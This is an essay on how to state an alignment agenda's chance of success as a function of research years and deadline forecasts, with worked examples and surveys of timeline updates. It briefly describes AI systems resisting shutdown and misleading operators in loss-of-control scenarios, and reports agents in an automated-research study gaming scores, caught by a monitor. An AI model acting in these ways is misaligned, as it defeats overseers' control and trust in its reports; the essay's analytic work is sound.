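# Stating an Alignment Agenda's Chance of Success for a Given Number of Years of Research

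## Why a single success estimate answers two questions at once

In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth gave his research programme for making advanced AI safe "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". A reader cannot tell from that figure alone how much it depends on his confidence in the research and how much on his expecting many years to do it.

Wentworth works in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can end up pursuing something nobody asked for. This is a nuisance if the system is weak, but it could be a catastrophe if the system is far more capable than people. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes how such a catastrophe, which it calls loss of control, might look.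 AI systems resist shutdown, mislead the people who run them and gather resources, and humans end up sidelined or dead. Wentworth's forecast ends with "in time" because a remedy would be useless after that.

An estimate of whether a plan will succeed in time also depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose two people both give the same plan a 50% chance. One is nearly certain that the plan would work given thirty years, but thinks there is only an even chance that dangerous AI will take that long to arrive. The other expects dangerous AI to be decades away, but thinks the plan is as likely as not to be a dead end. They disagree about both the plan and the time available, even though they give the same number. Wentworth's post does contain a separate clue to his view, which someone who hears only the 50% would miss. He puts his median for the arrival of AGI (artificial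 general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) at 10 to 15 years and calls that a gut estimate.

### Agendas, criteria and deadlines

An agenda is a research programme with a stated method for solving a stated alignment problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, sorts the work into agendas, and its companion page, *Methodology*, puts their number at about 70. The reviewers use the word loosely, grouping papers that share methods, aims, or just leaders and collaborators. Some groups are cohesive, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on tracing circuits inside neural networks. Others are much looser, such as "iterative alignment", the practice of nudging a model by optimising its output, which has no leader and which the people doing it hardly think of as a programme. It makes sense to ask for the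 circuits work's chance of success, but much less sense to ask for that of iterative alignment, because nobody has stated what finishing it would look like.

That missing statement is the success criterion, the observable result that would count as the agenda having worked. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, covers research that uses lightweight tools for reading a model's internal activity to solve concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals. One possible criterion is that auditors with these tools find a goal that a separate team has secretly trained into a model, nine times out of ten. A stricter critic might demand the same result on a model more capable than the auditors. The odds of meeting these two criteria could differ enormously, so a percentage given without a criterion can't be read as an estimate of either.

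The same trouble arises for alignment as a whole. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents (vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task), can safely get the main benefits of their capabilities, and have not lost control. He sets aside several harder standards. One requires techniques that let people scale safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. Another requires safety measures that burden a careful developer so little that it can keep pace with a reckless one. A third requires AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. A researcher could honestly estimate a 40% chance of success by Carlsmith's standard and a 2% chance by the last of these.

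The deadline is the date after which a solution comes too late, usually the arrival of AI capable of causing a catastrophe if misaligned. Nobody knows this date, so it should be stated as a probability distribution over dates, called a deadline forecast. For example, an older report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, treats each year of AI research as a trial with some small chance of success, and on one set of assumptions it gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. That number now looks outdated, but a deadline forecast needs the same form, a probability by a given year. AGI is only a stand-in for the deadline, and research may have to finish well before AGI arrives. Wentworth, for example, allows 18 to 24 months for building something usable from whatever understanding exists by then.

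A headline estimate, such as Wentworth's 50%, is a single probability that an agenda succeeds before the deadline, with no amount of time specified. Such estimates are also commonly given in words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), an alignment nonprofit, considers it "very unlikely" that the field will make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI described itself as increasingly pessimistic that humanity will solve alignment "in time".

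### Two agendas at 30%

An invented example shows the problem with leaving out the research time. In it, everyone knows that the deadline is exactly ten years away, and two agendas each have a stated 30% chance of success.

Researchers on the theory agenda are looking for a mathematical account of what a trained network is aiming at. They have good reasons to think such an account exists, but they expect the work to take decades. The shortcut agenda depends on the idea that one change to the training process removes deceptive behaviour. That idea is probably wrong, and experiments will mostly settle the question within five years.

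| Years of research | Theory agenda has succeeded | Shortcut agenda has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 27% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 70% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 31% |

With an extra decade before the deadline, the theory agenda's chance of success rises from 30% to 70%, while the shortcut agenda's rises from 30% to 31%. If the deadline comes five years early, the theory agenda's chance drops to 8% and the shortcut agenda's barely falls. The better bet therefore depends on how much time there is, but someone who saw only the two 30% estimates would call the agendas equal.

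A funder would want to spend money differently on the two agendas. If lavish hiring could get twenty years of theory done in ten, which is an optimistic assumption, it would raise the theory agenda's chance of success by 40 percentage points but the shortcut agenda's by only one. For the shortcut agenda, a sensible funder would pay for the decisive experiment early, so that most of the staff can move on once the result is known.

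The difference is just as large for a student choosing a career. Suppose she needs five years of training before she can contribute. In the theory agenda, 22 of the 30 percentage points fall in the five years after she arrives, so she could still affect most of its chance of success, whereas 27 of the shortcut agenda's 30 points fall before she finishes training. She may also disagree with everyone else about the deadline, in which case the 30% is no use to her because it assumes someone else's date.

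The difference matters most to a government considering a ten-year slowdown in AI development, which would raise the chance of success by 40 points if the theory agenda is the world's main hope but by only one point if the shortcut agenda is. It also matters in practice for MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands the problem far better, and says that technical research may not have time to succeed unless policy provides more. One defender of this strategy, commenting on MIRI's strategy update, is comfortable relying on the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time, but would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without it.

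The premise that alignment won't be solved in time is a reason to give researchers more time only if more time would improve their chance of success. If human researchers can't solve the problem however long they have, a temporary halt postpones the catastrophe, and one would have to argue for a lasting halt or another way to avoid it.

A MIRI update reports that in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expected time to AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. That is close to a deadline forecast, but the update doesn't estimate how likely the field would be to succeed given nine years, or twenty, or fifty. The nearest thing is a footnote reporting that two of MIRI's leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should first enhance human intelligence.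 This suggests that they would give ordinary researchers poor odds even with many years to work. Another commenter disagrees, and thinks a solution within ten years is possible, perhaps much sooner, partly because only 10 to 20 people have ever tried original approaches. All three could accept the nine-year median and still disagree just as much, because their disagreement is about the research.

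### Three meanings of success

So far "success" has meant that an agenda solves the technical problem it targets. People also use the word to mean that developers adopt the solution, or that the world avoids catastrophe. An agenda can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another.

A working method may go unused because it is slow, expensive or secret. Adoption by one developer may not be enough either. Carlsmith calls one actor's solution to alignment, in his sense, "very much not enough" to avoid loss of control. The world could still lose control soon afterwards because a rogue AI is already loose, the careful actor holds too small a share of power, or its solution doesn't keep up in a continuing race. Most agendas also have a narrower criterion for success than his. A tool that reliably finds hidden goals could fully meet its own criterion while nobody yet knew how to build a superintelligent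 agent without such goals.

The world can also avoid catastrophe without a successful agenda. Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it, where nobody builds superintelligent agents, and from handling it, where people build them but can safely use them only for restricted tasks such as mathematical research. Either avoiding or handling the problem could keep people safe.

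The probabilities can therefore differ widely. The theory agenda, for example, has a 30% chance of solving its technical problem in ten years. If developers would adopt the solution half the time, the chance of an adopted solution is 15%. The chance of no catastrophe might still be 80%, if governments are likely to restrain AI development or if the danger turns out to be milder than feared. Quoting the 80% as the agenda's chance of success would make the agenda look far more promising than it is. From here on, "success" means that an agenda has solved its own technical problem, unless adoption or avoided catastrophe is specified.

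### Odds for each amount of time

Anyone who estimates an agenda's chances should publish P(success | N years), the probability that the agenda has succeeded given N years of research, for several values of N, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. They should give the deadline forecast separately, so that a reader who finds it too gloomy can replace it and keep the rest. Averaging the success probabilities over possible deadlines, weighted by the forecast, recovers the single overall estimate. That estimate is enough for a reader who shares the forecaster's view of the deadline and only wants to know whether to expect a solution before it.

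There are few full examples of anyone following this reporting proposal. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry gives a theory of change, some names, a list of papers and an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff, but it doesn't give a probability of success or say how long the work would take. Arb Research also tabulates what the leaders of five large AI companies had said by late 2025. Their dates for fully automated AI research or superintelligence run from mid-2027 to 2035, and their probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from about zero to 25%. These are roughly a deadline and an outcome, but the table doesn't cover how the research in between might go.

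*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post from early 2026, offers the guess that about 10% of the work of alignment is done, or 20% excluding the laborious detail that AI systems might take over. The field is growing by about 20% a year, which multiplies the total work done by about two and a half in five years and raises the 10% to 25%. The post invites readers to substitute their own timelines. At the same growth rate, the 10% becomes about 14% after two years and 62% after ten.

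These figures are shares of the work done, so 62% means the problem is still unsolved. But the post's comparison of alignment with finished projects gives a forecaster most of what they need to turn shares into probabilities. By the author's rough estimates, obtained from AI models, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the rocketry leading up to and through the Apollo moon landings took about 3.5 million. Alignment has had about 10,000 so far. If the field keeps growing at 20% a year, that total will reach 30,000 in about six years and 3.5 million in about thirty-two. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that alignment is the size of steam-engine safety, a 40% chance that it is the size of Apollo, and a 40% chance that it needs a conceptual breakthrough that extra staff cannot speed up. Their estimate of the chance of success would then have to be at least 20%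 after ten years and at least 60% after thirty-five. The author calls steam-engine difficulty "a bit implausible" and has a gut feeling that the problem is easier than Apollo, but does not put odds on either.

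## The success curve and what a year of research means

An agenda's success curve is the function F(N) = P(success | N years), the chance that the agenda has met its success criterion by the end of year N, counting from the date of the estimate. A forecaster who gives an agenda a 20% chance after ten years of research and a 60% chance after thirty-five has specified two points on this curve. F(10) includes success in any of the first ten years, so the curve never falls as N increases.

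A badly chosen criterion can break that rule. Suppose an agenda counts as successful when auditors can find hidden goals in the best AI model of the day. Researchers might meet this criterion in 2028 but no longer meet it in 2030, when a developer releases a model with a different design. To avoid this, the forecaster has to say which kind of system the method must work on.

### The ceiling and the flat start

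Some agendas will fail however long people work on them, because a central assumption is false or what researchers are looking for doesn't exist. The success curve therefore levels off at a ceiling below 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the agenda can never work. The ceiling was 90% for the invented theory agenda and 31% for the shortcut agenda.

The curve is the product of this ceiling and a second quantity:

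F(N) = ceiling × G(N)

Here G(N) is the chance that N years are enough, assuming the agenda can work at all. After five years the shortcut agenda has reached 87% of its ceiling (27 out of 31) and the theory agenda 9% (8 out of 90). People can agree about the ceiling and disagree about G, and different evidence would settle disagreements about each. An argument that trained networks have no stable aims would lower the theory agenda's ceiling. A subproblem that took four years instead of one would mostly lower G.

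How G rises depends on how many discoveries have to be made one after another. For example, an agenda might have a ceiling of 60% and, if it can work, need twelve years on average. In one version, it needs a single discovery, which has the same chance of coming each year until it does. In the other, it needs three discoveries, each taking four years on average, and nobody can start on one before finishing the previous one.

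| Years of research | One discovery needed | Three needed in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 34% | 27% |
| 20 | 49% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 60% |

The three-discovery curve starts almost flat because early success would require three quick discoveries in a row. (Its formula is G(N) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = N/4.) By year twenty it is slightly ahead, because short and long waits tend to offset each other, which makes very long totals rarer. Requiring more discoveries can also lower the ceiling. If each of the three discoveries has an 84% chance of being possible, independently of the others, the chance that all three are possible is about 59%.

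Published models tend to use simpler shapes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of a race to build AGI, makes the chance of a safe AGI a concave function of research time. The chance starts near zero, rises fastest at the beginning, and approaches certainty with unlimited time, so the curve has no flat start and no ceiling below certainty. Leaving out the ceiling is easier to defend for a whole field than for one agenda, because a field can drop a failed agenda and try another. The concave shape is more of a problem, because it implies that the first year of delay raises the chance of a safe AGI the most, whereas for an agenda with three steps in order, the first year adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

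The success curve could also be a straight line. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at about 50%. It guesses that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, which would bring the risk close to zero in fifty years. This curve tracks the chance of avoiding catastrophe rather than of an agenda succeeding, but the reasoning about its shape applies to both. Progress slows as easy discoveries run out, but speeds up as more researchers join and as it becomes clearer which AI techniques the dangerous systems will use. The paper guesses that these effects combine into a roughly straight line, and adds that the average rate is linear even if progress isn't. But that is true of any path, so the average isn't enough for someone with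 a ten-year deadline. An average of one point a year over fifty years is consistent with a drop of thirty points in the first decade or a drop of only two.

### From the curve to the headline estimate

The success curve and the deadline forecast together give the headline estimate:

headline estimate = sum over n of P(deadline = n) × F(n)

An agenda's overall chance of success is the probability of each possible deadline multiplied by the chance that the agenda has succeeded by then, summed over all the deadlines. Here is the sum for an agenda with a 5% chance of success in two years, 20% in five, 40% in ten and 55% in twenty.

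| Deadline | Probability of this deadline | F(n) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 5 years | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| 10 years | 40% | 40% | 16 points |
| 20 years | 30% | 55% | 16.5 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | **37%** |

A real forecast would spread the probability over every year. If it included some chance that the deadline never comes, that chance would be multiplied by the ceiling.

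A reader who expects dangerous AI sooner can keep the F column and change the weights. With weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same agenda's headline estimate drops sharply to 21.5%, entirely because the reader expects an earlier deadline.

The sum is needed because reading the curve at a typical deadline can give the wrong chance of success. The median deadline in the table is ten years, which would give 40%, slightly too high. The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the deadline for the three-discovery agenda is equally likely to be two or eight years away. Its chance of success is about 10%, but the curve at the average deadline of five years shows only 8%.

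### Years granted and years that turn out to be available

"Given N years" can mean that somebody grants the researchers N years, for instance through a treaty that delays dangerous AI, or that dangerous AI happens to be N years away. The chance of success may differ between these cases because a late arrival is evidence about the technology. If nobody has built dangerous AI by 2046, then scaling up today's systems probably wasn't enough to produce it, and the first dangerous systems may work quite differently.

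Suppose the agenda in the 37% example develops tools for reading the internal activity of today's networks. There is a 60% chance that dangerous AI will resemble today's systems and a 40% chance that it will need a new design. After twenty years of work, the tools would have a 75% chance of succeeding if the design is familiar and 25% if it is new. A treaty that grants twenty years is not evidence about which design is coming, so the 60% and 40% stay the same and the chance of success is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%.

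Now suppose there is no treaty, and the deadline is twenty years away anyway. That is far more likely if dangerous AI needs a new design (60%) than if it doesn't (10%), so dangerous AI needs a new design in four out of five worlds with a twenty-year deadline. The chance of success across all worlds with that deadline is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%.

| Years | Success if design is familiar | Success if design is new | Chance of familiar design if deadline falls then | Success if years are granted | Success if deadline falls then |
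|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 28% | 8% | 85% | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 54% | 19% | 70% | 40% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% | 20% | 55% | 35% |

The last column falls between ten and twenty years, so it can't be a success curve, which never falls. It falls because the twenty-year row contains many more worlds where the tools are applied to an unfamiliar kind of AI, not because more research hurt the agenda.

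The headline formula is always valid with the last column, by the ordinary rule for averaging conditional probabilities. Here it gives about 34%. With the granted years it gives 37%, which is right only if the deadline and the time the research needs are independent, so that learning one would not change your estimate of the other. A deadline that depended only on politics might be nearly independent of the research time. When the two are linked, a forecaster can still use granted years by drawing a separate curve for each technology. In this example the formula gives about 42% if the design is familiar and 21% if it is new, and weighting these 60/40 gives 34% again.

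A late deadline doesn't always lower an agenda's chance of success for a given number of years of research. A mathematical theory that applies to any design would lose little value if the technology turned out differently than expected. And if the deadline is late because governments agreed to slow AI down, safety research may have had more money and attention than anyone expects today. Still, the philosopher Toby Ord gave general reasons to discount work on a distant threat in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people can't see far ahead clearly, so someone who works on a threat decades early may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

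A government considering a treaty wants to know what researchers would achieve if they were granted more years. Someone predicting whether the world will be ready in time needs the chance of success at the deadline that actually arrives. From here on, a success curve shows the chance of success for a given number of years granted.

### How much time there was, given success

Some people plan around the reverse question of how much time there was, given that alignment succeeded. In the 37% example, 16.5 of the 37 points come from the twenty-year deadline. So given that the agenda succeeded, the probability that there were twenty years is 16.5/37, or about 45%, up from 30% beforehand. The probability that there were only two years falls from 10% to about 1%.

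The argument for planning this way is that a plan matters most in the worlds where it can work, and those worlds tend to have more time. Someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years might therefore plan as if there were thirty. But much of that extra time may exist only because people worked to get it, for example by negotiating an agreement to delay building such AI. A planner who takes the extra time for granted may neglect that work.

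The reverse probability also doesn't show how promising an agenda is. If every value of F in the example were ten times smaller, the headline estimate would be 3.7% instead of 37%, but the probability that there were twenty years, given success, would still be 45%, because the common factor cancels. A researcher can therefore say "if we succeed, it will probably take twenty years" whether the agenda is excellent or nearly hopeless.

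### Calendar years and researcher-years

So far N has been a number of calendar years, but the amount of work done in a calendar year can vary widely. A field of 100 researchers that never grows does 1,000 researcher-years of work in a decade. If it grows by 20% a year, it does about 2,600, roughly half of it in the last three years. So for the growing field, moving the deadline from ten years to seven would remove 30% of the time but about half of the work.

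Counting researcher-years instead doesn't solve the problem, because some of the work has to happen in order and can't be divided among more researchers. An agenda might need twelve years of conceptual work by one small group and, at the same time, 600 researcher-years of experiments that any number of people can share. With 30 people on the experiments, the agenda takes twenty years. With 60 people the experiments take ten years, and with 600 they take one, but the agenda takes twelve years in both cases because the conceptual work takes that long.

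Alignment researchers disagree strongly about how much of their field's work is conceptual. People who think alignment lacks its basic concepts tend to worry more about calendar time than staff numbers. They argue that talented newcomers usually start their own research direction instead of speeding up someone else's, and that some sciences had to wait for a new generation to see past an awkward framework. People who expect progress from testing and repairing real models are more optimistic about hiring, since many teams can do that work at once.

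Ord compares sequential work to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next. This is one of his reasons for starting deep research early, though it is the one he is least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested that work needs to start a couple of years ahead at most, which would matter little for a deadline decades away but a great deal for one five years away.

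AI researchers would face the same constraint. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers it implausible that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Standard growth models assume this. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Some computations in an AI experiment must also wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without shortening each one.

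Trammell writes about technological progress in general, particularly research that makes AI more capable, but nothing in his argument exempts alignment research. He does expect AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and results immediately. But their similarity is a weakness, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly the benefit of extra AI workers runs out, and proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period.

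By contrast, the early-2026 forum post that compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo measures difficulty in person-years. Its figure of 10,000 for the work done so far on alignment is the middle of a range from 3,600 to 27,000. It also roughly estimates that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. That is less work than it took to make steam engines safe. Total person-years are a poor guide to when work will finish on a problem that needs a conceptual breakthrough.

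### Better models to study, and models that do the work

Alignment researchers depend on AI progress for something to study. A team working on how advanced models deceive people will learn more from a model capable of elaborate deception than from one that can barely hold a conversation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint in AI development, therefore makes the knowledge gained from a month of safety research depend on how capable current models are. It also assumes strongly diminishing returns to resources, so quadrupling the share of them devoted to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

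These are assumptions, and there is little data to check them against. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) says that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. It also reports an argument by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Anthropic sells such models, so his opinion alone shouldn't count for much. Some experimental evidence now supports a narrow version of the claim, although it also comes from Anthropic.

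*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of an alignment researcher's job. The August study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people can already describe and measure.

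The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train the problem out of a small open model. Each had to describe its method before seeing any results and get an AI monitor to approve its code. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could read and extend one another's work but could not copy good behaviour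 from a stronger model. The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method closed. Anthropic reports scores from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. For every failure, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

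For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it trained on, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Telling agents to start from the human ideas did not measurably change their results.

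The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its score partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Excluding those three raises the agents' average time to 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods which humans then refine.

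A second experiment was closer to what a developer might want. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only those ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally well aligned overall.

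All of this work had benchmarks, and the main experiments took half an hour each. Some alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those because each test takes so long. Agents also can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered or learned to measure. The study didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance, though none of these became a reported result.

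The study is good evidence that a research year in 2026 can contain far more testing of fixes for known failures than one in 2021, when such agents weren't available. It doesn't show how much faster a whole agenda would go. If this kind of testing takes up 70% of an agenda's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole agenda would go about 2.7 times faster, because the other 30% takes as long as before. If testing takes up only 20% of the time, as it might for the theory agenda, the whole agenda would go only about 1.2 times faster.

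### Stating the effort path

A success curve needs a stated effort path, meaning the staff, money, computing power and AI assistance assumed for each of the N years. "40% after ten years" could mean ten years with fifty people and 2026 tools, or ten years in which staff numbers double and AI agents run most of the experiments. Two forecasters who agree about the research may still give different values for F(10) because they assume different effort paths.

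Models of AI progress already do something similar for capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures time on a "research clock", which counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. If capacity doubles every year and a developer halves the pace of its research, a result due after three years arrives after about 3.9 years rather than six, because so much of the capacity comes late. A forecaster could use a similar clock for an alignment agenda, as long as they also said which parts of the work have to happen in order, since those parts would still need calendar years.

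The path should also match the reason the time is available. A treaty that freezes AI development gives researchers more years but leaves them studying the models that existed when it began, with roughly the same AI assistance. Ten years of ordinary AI progress would give them better models and more capable assistants, which would help most near the end. An agenda might have a 30% chance of success under the freeze and 40% under ordinary progress, or the reverse if it mainly needs slow conceptual work and the newer models are harder to understand. A government deciding whether to sign the treaty needs the curve for a freeze, because one that assumes ordinary progress could badly mislead it.

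The path used in the headline formula may also need to depend on the deadline. If dangerous AI arrives in five years, AI systems will probably have become very useful for research before then, so the five-year row may need a path with much more AI assistance than the first five years of the twenty-year row. A forecaster who uses one path for every deadline should at least say so.

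## Separating deadline news from agenda news in a revised estimate

A researcher may lower a headline estimate because dangerous AI looks closer or because the agenda looks less likely to succeed. Deadline news is evidence that changes the deadline forecast, while agenda news, such as a proof or a failed experiment, changes the success curve. Someone who sees only the headline estimate can't tell which kind of news changed it, and one kind can raise the estimate while the other lowers it.

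The agenda with the 37% headline estimate had a success curve of 5%, 20%, 40% and 55% at two, five, ten and twenty years, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% on deadlines at those dates. If a developer releases a surprisingly capable model and the agenda's researchers change the deadline probabilities to 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the headline estimate drops to 20.5%, though nobody has learned anything about the research.

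The same month, one of their experiments goes better than expected, and they raise the curve to 5%, 25%, 50% and 65%. The agenda's chance of success with ten years of research rises from 40% to 50%, and the headline estimate rises to 24.75%. That is still 12.25 points below the previously published estimate, so anyone who compares only the two published numbers may conclude that the agenda is in trouble.

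### Dividing the fall

There are four possible headline estimates, depending on which curve goes with which forecast.

| | Old success curve | New success curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Old deadline forecast** | 37% | 45% |
| **New deadline forecast** | 20.5% | 24.75% |

If the researchers change the deadline forecast first, the estimate falls by 16.5 points, and the better curve then raises it by 4.25. If they change the curve first, the estimate rises by 8 points, and the new deadlines then lower it by 20.25. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total fall of 12.25 points.

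The order matters because the experiment improved the agenda's chances mostly at ten and twenty years. The old forecast put 70% of the probability on those deadlines and the new one puts 25% there, so the experiment raises the overall chance of success about half as much under the new forecast. The order wouldn't matter if the experiment had raised the chance of success by five points at every deadline, because the overall chance would then rise by five points under any forecast.

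Averaging the two orders gives about −18.4 points for the deadline news and +6.1 for the agenda news. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. It is a reasonable convention, but 6.1 points is not the experiment's one true effect, because the experiment added 8 points for someone who never believed the short deadlines and 4.25 for someone who believed them all along.

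The researchers should therefore publish both curves and both deadline forecasts, so that readers can divide the change however they like. Readers who see only the totals for deadline news and agenda news can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the researchers find a quick route to success but discover that their slower fallback is less likely to work. The chance of success rises from 20% to 32% at five years and falls from 55% to 47% at twenty. Weighted by the old deadline forecast, these changes add 2.4 points to the overall estimate and subtract 2.4, so a division would show no agenda news. A government considering a twenty-year treaty would still want to know that the chance of success at twenty years had fallen by eight points.

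### How often deadline forecasts move

Deadline news arrives every few months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released a new model of AI progress on December 31, 2025, and revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Among other events, it forecasts the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this event from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

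Much of their reasoning concerned time horizons, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Unlike the faster doubling, this change reduces how much progress is needed. The update doesn't give each reason's share of the shift, so a reader who accepts the faster doubling but rejects the lower requirement can't tell how much of the shift to keep.

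Other forecasts moved the opposite way at about the same time. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from its users, about 1,700 of them for the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Another of its questions is about "general AI", which forecasters expect later.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
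| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved fourteen months later between August 2025 and June 2026, while the AI Futures forecasters moved theirs earlier. The Metaculus median for general AI also moved earlier, by four months between October and June. A researcher revising an estimate that spring could have found a respectable source for either longer or shorter timelines. By late October, Metaculus forecasters had moved both dates earlier, with general AI moving by more than two years.

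The largest change came in November. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four METR researchers concluded that the company's AI progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group.

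The evidence for this shift is hard to check. METR puts the speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, and Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from records of real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He says the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts.

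The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He made only minor changes to his views after METR's report. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. How much a report counts as deadline news depends on what the forecaster already believed, so readers learn little from "timelines shortened" unless they can see the earlier forecast.

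### Events that stand in for the deadline

All of these forecasts are about stand-ins for the deadline, such as the arrival of an automated coder, which could come well before the deadline itself. Mowshowitz lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has a given capability, until it has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. The point where human decisions can no longer change the outcome is probably closest to an agenda's deadline.

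The gap between a stand-in and the real deadline can be large and uncertain. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28 months, with half of the probability between about 8 and 117 months. They also put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Some presumably thought that an existing system might qualify, and others may not have updated their predictions. Either way, a safety researcher could learn little from that quarter about how much time is left.

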